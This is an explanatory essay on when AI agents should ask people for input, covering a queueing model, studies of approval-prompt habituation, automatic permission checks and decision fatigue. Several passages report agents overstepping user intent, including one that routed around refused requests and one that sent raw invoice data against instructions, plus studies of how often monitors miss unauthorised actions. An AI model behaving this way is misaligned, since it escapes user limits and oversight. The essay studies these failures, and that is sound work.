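Fan-out also doesn't determine which agent the person should help first. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021) addresses this problem for robots that sometimes get stuck and need a human operator. It splits the problem by robot, calculates a priority score for each one, and assigns operators by score, which is much easier than planning for the whole fleet at once. Unlike a stuck robot, though, an AI agent with a question may be able to look up the answer and no longer need the person.

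### A model of agents that can look things up

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, built a mathematical model around this option. Each agent has one task with one missing detail, such as which company holds the family's boiler service contract. Time passes in equal periods. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the detail, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working until the answer comes. The person is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period.

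A central controller makes all the decisions, and tries to keep the expected total of four costs as low as possible:

- Delay, w: charged for every period in which a task is unfinished, and higher for urgent tasks.
- Search, c: charged for each search.
- Interruption, κ: charged when an agent sends a question.
- Answering, η: charged when the person answers one.

If an agent finds the detail it asked about before the person gets to its question, it withdraws the question. Only the interruption then counts against the agent's share of the person's attention, because the person didn't have to answer.

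The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the detail at all. Let p be the probability that they do, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The chance of success falls with each failed search because each failure makes it more likely that the detail isn't there. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. The chance is 21% after one failure, 14% after two, and 2% after five.

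### When to stop searching

Wang and colleagues show that if the boiler agent has finished everything else, it needs only two limits on failed searches, one for when to ask and one for when to give up searching after it has asked. Their example uses the probabilities above, with penalties of 1 for each period of delay, 1 for an answer and 0.1 for a search, and assumes the parent is available half the time.

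| Cost of interrupting the parent | Failed searches before the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

After asking, the agent goes on searching whenever the parent is unavailable, until five searches have failed in total. The cost of the interruption no longer matters, since the agent has already paid it. What a successful search can still save is the answer, worth 1, and an average wait of two periods, also worth 1 each. So the agent searches as long as:

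q(k) × (η + w/a) > c, which here means q(k) × 3 > 0.1

The left side is 0.13 after four failures, so a fifth search is worthwhile, but it falls to 0.07 after five, so a sixth isn't. If the interruption cost is 60, the agent searches six times before asking, because a successful search would avoid that cost.

When interrupting the person is only slightly disruptive, the agent should ask at once and keep looking for the answer while it waits, though many people would expect it to look before asking.

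### Why an agent with other work should ask sooner

It seems natural for an agent with plenty to do to put its question off. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be right. Suppose one search is enough to establish whether the records contain the detail, and the chance that they do is 50%. Delay, interruption and answering cost 1 each, a search costs 0.1, and the parent is again available half the time. Their formulas give these expected costs:

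| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the parent is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses no working time by searching for an answer. An agent with other work has to postpone that work to search, and even if the search succeeds, it needs another period to finish. If it asks the parent immediately, it may get the answer while it works, but the parent then has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%.

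In this example, the switch from searching to asking happens only when the chance of finding the detail is between 42% and 52.5%. But when agents could search repeatedly, an extra period of work raised the average number of answers in at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues tried.

Letting the agent withdraw questions has a similar effect. If it couldn't search after asking, its total loss would be 4.00 if it asked at once and 3.60 if it searched first, so it would search first. If it can keep searching and withdraw the question, it asks at once, which lowers the loss to 3.55. Compared with searching first, finishing sooner reduces the loss by 0.75 and searching less reduces it by 0.05, while more interruptions add 0.50 and more answers add 0.25. The parent again answers 75% of the time instead of 50%, even though the agent can withdraw its questions.

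Wang and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask. That is fair, but asking first is only slightly better here. The parent gives 50% more answers for a saving of 0.05, or about 1%. If the true burden of an answer on the parent were more than 1.2 instead of 1, the agent should search first. A designer who slightly underrates the parent's time would end up with an agent that asks too much.

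### Which question should the parent answer first?

A simple system would give each question a score, based on how urgent it is and how likely the agent is to find the answer itself, and show the parent the highest. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always right, because the best order can depend on which other questions are waiting. Their proof uses three tasks, which could be the parent's:

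| Task | Missing detail | Delay cost per period | Chance that one search finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | Who holds the service contract | 4 | 75% |
| Trip | Whether the grandmother can manage stairs | 1 | 10% |
| Party | Which cake the child wants | 0.5 | 0% |

The parent is always available but answers only one question per period. A search costs 0.01, and asking and answering a question costs a combined 0.10. The agents have no other work.

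With only the boiler and the trip, the parent should answer the boiler question first while the trip agent searches. The first period costs 5 in delay, 0.10 for the question and 0.01 for the search. The trip agent has a 90% chance of finding nothing, in which case it needs another period and an answer, at a cost of 1.10. The expected total is 6.10, slightly less than the 6.14 for answering the trip question first while the boiler agent searches.

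Adding the party reverses the order:

- Boiler first: 5.5 + 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 7.65
- Trip first: 5.5 + 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 5.2 = 7.36

The last two terms in each line are the cost of the questions that remain. If the parent answers the boiler question first, the trip and party questions will probably both still need answers, at a cost of 2.2. If the parent answers the trip question first, the boiler agent will probably find the contract in the meantime, leaving only the party question, at a cost of 0.6. Answering the party question first is worse than either, at 7.86.

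Such reversals seem rare. In nearly 4,000 random sets of three tasks, the third task changed which of the other two should come first in 2.0% of cases, and changed the best decision in only 0.8%. A system that ranks questions by a simple score may therefore do well enough for a family.

### Putting a price on delay

Finding the best plan for every possible situation quickly becomes impractical as tasks are added. Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut, the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP). It first calculates the lowest expected cost of each task if it had a person to itself, and of each pair of tasks if they shared one. The price of sharing for tasks i and j is:

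price(i, j) = cost of i and j sharing a person − cost of i alone − cost of j alone

PCP estimates the cost of a set of tasks by adding the costs of the individual tasks and the prices of all the pairs. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest total of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

Suppose searching can't help with any of the parent's three tasks. If each were the only task, the losses would be 4.1, 1.1 and 0.6, or 5.8 in total. In each pair, the less urgent task waits one extra period, which adds 1 for the boiler and the trip, 0.5 for the boiler and the party, and 0.5 for the trip and the party. Adding these to 5.8 gives an estimate of 7.8, which is exactly the lowest possible loss. The estimate isn't always exact when searches might succeed or agents have other work.

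In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, PCP cost 0.07% more than the best possible plan on average, and 1.87% more at worst. Wang and colleagues also compared it with three common rules:

| Rule | Average saving from PCP |
|---|---|
| Ask about the most urgent task and never search | 18% |
| Work until stuck, search once, then ask | 29% |
| Ask in random order and never search | 31% |

PCP keeps most of these savings even without the prices. A version in which each agent weighs searching against asking as if it had the parent to itself cost only about 1% more than the full policy. The prices matter more in bigger groups. In separate simulations, they saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, though very few people run 48 agents.

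The prices give agents another reason to search rather than ask. A successful search spares the agent a wait and frees the person to answer another agent's question. An agent that considers only its own task ignores the benefit to other agents, so it searches too little and asks too much.

Wang and colleagues then had language-model agents, running on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, do the work. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver by a deadline it hadn't been told. A search gave it six documents, most of them decoys such as drafts and outdated versions. The agents chose the right supplier in all 640 tasks, so the policies differed only in how well they coordinated.

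PCP had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies when the person was always available and searches were expensive. Its prices helped most when searches were expensive and the person was available only a quarter of the time. In that setting, PCP asked three questions instead of four per group of four tasks and cost 11% less than the version without prices. The saving varied widely, with ten groups per setting, but the model predicted a similar figure, 9%.

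The test used real agents, but a script stood in for the person and always returned the correct deadline. The test therefore shows that agents can follow the policy, but not how people would respond to it.

### If answers get worse under load

People may look less closely as requests pile up, which would weaken the case for asking early. The model leaves this out and treats a person's tenth answer in a row as being as good as the first. In the example with one period of other work, asking at once saves 0.05 but needs an extra quarter of an answer on average. Mistakes would cancel that saving if they added an expected loss of 0.2 per answer, for example if 5% of answers were wrong and putting each one right added a loss of 4.

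It would also change what to do when the parent is free. When no search can help and a task is nearly out of other work, PCP never lets an available person rest while questions wait. The best policy is different in models where workload affects performance. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) describes a worker whose speed depends on how busy they have been. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) summarises the result, which it credits to Savla and Frazzoli: to keep up with as many tasks as possible, give an idle person a new one only if their recent workload is at or below a threshold. Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018), in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, similarly find that a person should work up to a set limit and then alternate between work and rest. Both models take the idea that performance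 depends on workload from psychology, but neither is about people answering agents' questions, so we can't use them to tell where a parent's threshold would be.

Pricing tasks in pairs might fail altogether, because no pair of questions is enough to overload anyone. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem. Suppose twelve agents each have nine periods of other work, and the person can answer one question per period. The person can easily answer any two questions in time, so every price starts at zero, but they can't answer all twelve in time. A version of PCP that postponed questions whenever the options looked equally good did 43% worse than the best plan. Wang and colleagues solve this by breaking ties in favor of answering now. This works because answering early does no harm in their model, but it could add to the problem if answering several questions in a row made the later answers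 worse.

The model also assumes that the agents' questions don't affect how available the parent is. A parent who gets too many questions may mute all the agents. If that cut availability from 50% to 40% per period, the average wait for a free moment would rise from 2 periods to 2.5, for urgent questions as well as trivial ones. When Wang and colleagues had the controller misjudge availability by 20 percentage points, the average cost stayed within 1% of the best possible. But availability was fixed in that test, so the agents' questions couldn't reduce it.

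Real people also tend to answer several questions in one sitting, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The order of the questions would then matter less within a sitting, and having every question ready when the parent sat down would matter more.

### If answers take time to form

In the model, an available person answers within one period because they already know the answer. The parent knows which cake the child wants, but may need three days to choose a week for Lisbon, mostly spent waiting to talk to the grandmother. The parent can still answer other questions during those three days. The agents therefore compete for the minutes the parent spends reading and replying, while several slow decisions can be in progress at once.

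Raising some questions early is therefore more useful. If the trip agent spends a day searching old emails before it mentions the dates, the parent may settle them on the fourth day instead of the third. The parent should probably hear about the slowest decision first, even if it isn't the most urgent. When searching can't help and the agents have no other work, the model instead orders questions strictly by urgency, so the dates would come last if the trip were the least urgent task.

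But withdrawing a question could then waste the parent's effort. By the time the agent finds an answer itself, the parent may have spent an evening on the question and phoned the grandmother about it.

The agent may also find the wrong detail. Wang and colleagues assume that every successful search returns the correct one, which is reasonable for a service contract. If the parent hasn't yet chosen a week, no search can find the choice. But last summer's emails may well contain "the second week of July", and an agent that took this for the answer would withdraw its question and book that week.

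## What happens to people's judgement when agents ask too often?

Suppose that by Friday the parent has approved sixty requests from the three agents, mostly to open a web page or read the family calendar, and none has caused trouble. The sixty-first is to pay a non-refundable deposit on an apartment for the wrong week. The parent may well tap "approve" without reading it. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal that seldom matters.

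It is sensible to approve some requests without reading them properly. If one request in 500 matters and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, the parent has to read for almost three hours to catch it. But a designer who relies on the parent's approval to stop mistakes then has much less protection than if the parent had read all sixty requests before tapping.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

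Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. As they worked, Claude Code asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

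Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall in the refusal rate may partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts, rather than habituation alone. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If careful testers got through 30 prompts in a session and careless ones got through 80, only careless testers would remain after the fiftieth prompt, and the refusal rate would drop even if nobody's attention had changed.

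Habituation during the session also can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have brought the habit from earlier work. They also had little to lose in a test environment. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully.

Anthropic ran the comparison and also sells the automatic check, which did far better than the testers. The developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions wears down their attention, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

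Some independent evidence suggests that people grow less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

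However, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. People may therefore save their attention for requests that look risky, which would work well if they could recognise risky requests at a glance. The testers' results suggest that they often can't, or that they overestimate how carefully they check.

### Three per cent of commands and 39% of plans

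Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This suggests that agents should ask fewer, larger questions, which batching alone doesn't achieve.

There are good reasons to expect people to judge plans better than individual commands. A plan usually comes before the work, when changes take little effort. It also describes what the agent is trying to do, which users can compare with what they want, whereas a command is one technical step. It is also clearer what a user means by refusing a plan. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still keeping within the limits they had tried to set.

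But the two refusal rates don't show that people pay more attention to plans. A plan contains more to object to. Suppose it has 16 independent steps, and the user would refuse each one 3% of the time if asked separately. The chance that they object to at least one is:

1 − 0.97^16 = 0.39

That is exactly the rate for plans, with no difference in attention at all.

A low refusal rate also doesn't show carelessness. If nearly all commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. People may also send back a good plan just to add a detail. A fairer test would be to hide the same dangerous command in a plan and count how many people found it. They might miss it more often than with separate prompts if it were one line in a plan of forty.

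*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed each action, another reviewed only those that an automatic check passed on, and a third set rules in advance.

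| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| An automatic check, then the person | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

With the automatic check, 7 of the 10 prompts were about something the user hadn't requested, compared with 7 of 18 without it. Each prompt therefore deserved more attention, but people approved slightly more of the unrequested actions than without the check.

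This is only weak evidence against asking less often. Eighteen prompts in a session of a few minutes may be too few for habituation to set in, in which case removing some would have helped little. The actions were also fairly harmless, and some participants may simply have wanted the lounge pass.

The results for rules are more worrying. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt about as much in control as the other groups. Yan can't say why they approved so many, and recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. Still, a parent who is offered a settings page may not decide much in advance.

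### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Code review provides evidence over months instead of minutes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in open-source projects. Their 11,429 reviews covered about seven months of 2025. A reviewer can approve a change, ask for revisions or just leave comments.

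The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of reviews. The median time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers approved more because they had become habituated and were looking less closely, combined with a growing workload. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back their comments most. But the same pattern would appear if the code had improved, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on and more to approve.

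Approvals may have risen because the agents earned reviewers' trust. Companies updated their agents during 2025, and reviewers may have noticed that the code changes were getting better. Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date. This counts against a general improvement in the agents, though not decisively, because experience and date increase together for any one reviewer. The changes didn't get smaller over the period, so later reviews weren't easier in that respect. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if quality had improved.

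A backlog could also explain part of this shift. The 13.5 hours include the time a change waited before anyone opened it, so the figure isn't evidence that people read more slowly. Someone with twenty changes to review before lunch may write fewer comments even if they are as alert as ever. A backlog calls for fewer requests or more reviewers, whereas making requests look different from one another might also reduce habituation.

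In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers therefore hadn't become more lenient in general. A backlog alone would have affected both kinds of code, unless reviewers rushed mainly the agents' changes. But the comparison can't show whether reviewers approved more of the agents' code out of habit or because the agents had earned their trust, since either would affect only the agents' code.

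To tell whether reviewers were right to trust the agent, researchers would need to know whether the approved code later caused more bugs. If reviewers approved more and the bug rate stayed flat, their trust was probably justified.

An experiment could measure habituation more directly. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, consider people who make repeated decisions with advice from software. They define the habituation effect at a given decision as:

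average outcome if people have had the software for every decision so far − average outcome if they are getting it for the first time now

Researchers can estimate this by giving people the software at different, randomly chosen times. In a study of approval prompts, everyone might work for two hours, with prompts starting immediately for some people and after 90 minutes for others. Everyone would then see the same dangerous request at the same minute. Any difference in their responses would come from the earlier prompts, not from the length of the session or from some people being quicker to click. It could still reflect decision fatigue, which would also grow with the number of prompts. Such designs are uncommon. Of 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time.

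### When more review lets more danger through

If reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up, a system could become less safe by asking more often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Of these, 83 counted as dangerous because Turan judged that they needed a person's approval or should be blocked. A language model and some fixed rules gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and a simulated reviewer decided the rest.

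The reviewer's reliability at request number n, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, was:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, reaching 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

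Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the system should send to the reviewer.

| Requests before tiring (C) | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything | Best share to send | Danger let through at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| 25 | 57% | 64% | 42% |
| 50 | 39% | 72% | 22% |

In each case, sending the reviewer everything let more danger through than sending about two thirds. As Turan says, this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. If the reviewer never tired, sending everything would be safest.

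Asking less often is safer only if the software can pick out the safe actions reasonably well. If C = 25 and the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions catches about 40 of the 83 dangerous ones. If the software instead picks 45 actions at random to run without review, the reviewer sees the other 80 and catches only about 34. Random selection does worse because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five dangerous actions, and nobody catches the ones that run automatically. But if the 45 actions include all 42 safe ones and only three dangerous ones, the reviewer catches about 52.

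Two thirds shouldn't become a design target either. Turan deliberately filled the set with hard cases, and two thirds of its actions were dangerous. Where danger is rare, as it probably is for an agent that mostly compares flights, the best share of actions to send to a person could be far smaller.

Real reviewers also start out much less reliable than the simulated one, which catches 100% of dangerous commands at first. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early on. Turan acknowledges that people make mistakes even when fresh, and proposes measuring the curve in a human study. Anthropic's two figures can't replace such a study because they come from different people and give little information about the shape of the curve between them.

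### Letting software check the routine requests

An automatic check removes most of the prompts. Another AI model looks at each action the agent proposes, allows ordinary ones and blocks those that seem risky. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. Anthropic made this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the built-in default on every plan. The makers of Cursor have introduced a similar check. In *Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason for it, that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

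In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Together they would have blocked 943, so the testers would have added less than one percentage point. Careful reviewers might add more, but these figures suggest that asking a typical user to approve every command as well adds very little protection.

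Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

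Automatic checks have more trouble with actions that would be fine if the user had wanted them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user intended. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the risk but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the check shouldn't replace careful human review where a lot is at stake.

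*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the checks in three products missed between 67% and 92% of actions outside what the user had authorised. When the researchers added a statement of what the user had authorised, the checks missed between 8% and 26% and blocked fewer legitimate actions. The samples were small, with 24 to 84 unauthorised actions per product, but the improvement was large in all three.

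This is stronger evidence for asking larger questions than the refusal rates for plans. If the user settles once what the agent may do, software can apply that answer consistently to hundreds of actions. For the Lisbon trip, a check only for danger would let the agent buy four tickets for the wrong week. A check against the parent's limits, such as "the second week, up to €1,250, and nothing non-refundable until the camp confirms its dates", could stop the purchase. The difficulty is getting the parent to state those limits, since most of Yan's participants preferred to decide later.

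### Predicting what the person would say

An agent could also learn from a person's past answers and stop asking when it can guess the next one. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people whether they would let an imagined assistant share personal details with other services, such as passport information with a travel-booking tool. They built a program that predicted each person's answers from that person's other answers and those of similar people.

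The program was right 85.1% of the time. On the quarter of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, so it could answer those and leave the rest to the person. Accuracy was 66.9% for someone with no history and rose to 77.7% after the program had seen their answers for only one to four tasks.

However, people had said yes to 69% of these requests, so always saying yes would have been right 69% of the time. Without any history, the program was right slightly less often. Even with the full history, it granted 15.2% of the requests that the person would have refused.

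Wu and colleagues also tested it only on requests to which people had answered "always" or "never". On average, participants gave these lasting answers to only about 45% of requests. For the rest, they decided only for that occasion and wanted the assistant to ask again. The results therefore provide little evidence about requests on which people want to keep their options open, as the undecided parent does.

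A more basic problem is that past approvals may be mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the imagined assistant needed the details it requested, they agreed to the request about 78% of the time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A program that perfectly predicted the choices of Anthropic's testers would have approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

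An agent should therefore give more weight to answers that a person has clearly thought about, such as a refusal with a reason. Yan suggests that the agent look for a pattern in past answers and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. If the parent has approved five emails to the grandmother, the agent could ask whether it may email her without asking first from now on. It would still ask before emailing anyone else.

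### Showing what an approval will do

People can also approve something harmful because the prompt doesn't tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run setup.py permits whatever the script contains. When reading a prompt doesn't help people judge the request, they have another reason to stop reading prompts.

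*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

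Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's consequence, with a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

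| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. It is uncertain whether arranging those facts by consequence, as the fourth interface did, helped further. After adjustment, the fourth interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the third, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

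From the first interface to the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by about 31 points and approvals of safe requests fell by about six. A general reluctance to approve requests therefore accounts for only a small part of the drop in unsafe approvals.

For the Lisbon trip, the prompt "Approve payment of €1,140?" leaves the parent to remember everything else. A better prompt would add that the flights are for the second week of July, that the airline won't refund them, and that the camp hasn't published its schedule. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo an action and how. The software should take these facts from the booking where it can, because an agent that has misunderstood the dates would also get them wrong in the prompt.

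The study can't show whether such prompts still work after weeks of use. Participants made only 12 decisions each, and they had good reason to stay alert because half the requests were unsafe. Even with the short description, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while 13.6% of Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single dangerous command among routine ones, refused it. The tasks were too different to attribute the whole gap to habituation, but Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare.

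The better prompts also take about twice as long to answer. At 33 seconds each, the parent's sixty approvals would take 33 minutes, and most people would probably start skimming well before the end. An agent could use the better prompts for the few requests that matter, such as the flights and the apartment, if software handles the web pages and the calendar.

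## Does making many decisions wear people out?

The parent may also judge the sixty-first request badly because the first sixty were tiring. Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions makes later decisions worse. If the hypothesis is right, an agent should limit how much it asks in a day, leave time for rest and raise important questions while the parent is fresh.

The supposed mechanism is called ego depletion. In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had resisted eating chocolates gave up sooner on a frustrating puzzle. People who had agreed to give a speech against their own beliefs also gave up sooner, but the effect was much weaker in people who had no choice about the speech. The researchers concluded that self-control and choosing draw on the same limited mental resource, which runs down with use.

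### Parole before and after lunch

The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, and two meal breaks split the day into three sessions. They ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and nearly zero by the end. After the break, the rate returned to about 65%.

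Danziger and colleagues suggest that depleted judges chose the easier option of refusing and leaving things as they were. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and favourable rulings 7.4. But the judges ate and rested at the same time, so the study can't separate tiredness from hunger or mood.

The result also depends on the cases being heard in an unplanned order. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because the order mostly followed the arrival of the prisoners' lawyers, and judges chose their breaks without knowing the details of the next case. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, who interviewed people involved in the hearings, disagreed. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and judges grant such prisoners parole less often. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for whether the prisoner had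 a lawyer, but they didn't say whether it was still as large.

*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) used a simulation to show that a judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern by not starting long cases just before a break. With five minutes left, 12% of the cases that will end favourably are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of those that will end unfavourably. If 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, only about 13% of the cases that fit do. The judge therefore appears to get harsher as the break approaches, even though they would rule the same way on each case at any time of day.

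This explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long the next case will take, which Glöckner admits is a strong assumption. Without that assumption, the simulated drop was only about 15%, and it arose because Danziger and colleagues had left out the last 5% of cases in each session. Scheduling may therefore explain only part of the decline.

Newer data from the same parole system show a smaller decline. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings, including those at the ends of sessions, and found a drop from 60% to around 30%. Prisoners who appeared later were again less likely to have a lawyer, but the decline didn't depend on that. Meier and colleagues also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were managing their time in this way.

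Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, and the team's main analysis, of whether parole reduces reoffending, needs the order of cases to be arbitrary. Still, I doubt the whole decline was a scheduling accident. But making decisions may not have caused it, since Meier and colleagues list hunger, mood and general tiredness as alternatives. They also cite a study of asylum judges that found the opposite pattern, with fewer grants to the applicants heard earlier.

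### The missing resource

Psychologists often measure the size of an effect by d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% in favourable rulings corresponds to a d of 1.96, which is very large for an effect of tiredness.

Ego depletion now looks far too weak to explain decision fatigue. In 2010, an analysis of 198 tests put the average effect size (d) at about 0.6, but later researchers argued that journals had mostly published the positive results. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment with 2,142 participants and found a d of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Baumeister objected that the task differed from his original ones. A second project, led by his collaborator Kathleen Vohs, involved 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants and found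 a d of 0.06.

These were short laboratory tasks, so they can't rule out that a full day of decisions is tiring. Decision fatigue could also occur without a limited resource running out. People might become less willing to make an effort the longer they work, and so gather less information before they decide.

### Tired and fresh nurses on the same phone line

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested this second version on nurses at 1177, a Swedish medical advice phone line. Their study is a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the new data. Otherwise, they could look at the data first and call almost any change over the day "decision fatigue". They could attribute shorter calls to tired nurses asking fewer questions, or longer calls to tired nurses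 needing more time.

A nurse at 1177 rates how urgently each caller needs to see someone, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". Andersson and colleagues predicted two effects of fatigue:

- Nurses would more often give the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint, because they would rely on habit instead of asking more questions.
- They would give higher urgency ratings on average, because sending a patient to a doctor is the safe choice when a nurse hasn't ruled out something serious.

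The full data covered 231,076 phone calls and 174 nurses, but the main tests used two much smaller samples. The first came from weekday afternoons, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for 0.6 hours and handled about four. The same pool of nurses worked both shifts at different times. The service passed calls to the two groups in a nearly random order, so whether a caller reached a tired nurse or a fresh one was close to chance.

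The second sample was used to compare calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. It included only busy periods, with at least five calls on each side of the break and no more than five minutes between calls.

Andersson and colleagues weighed the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if fatigue has no effect / probability of the data if fatigue has the predicted effect

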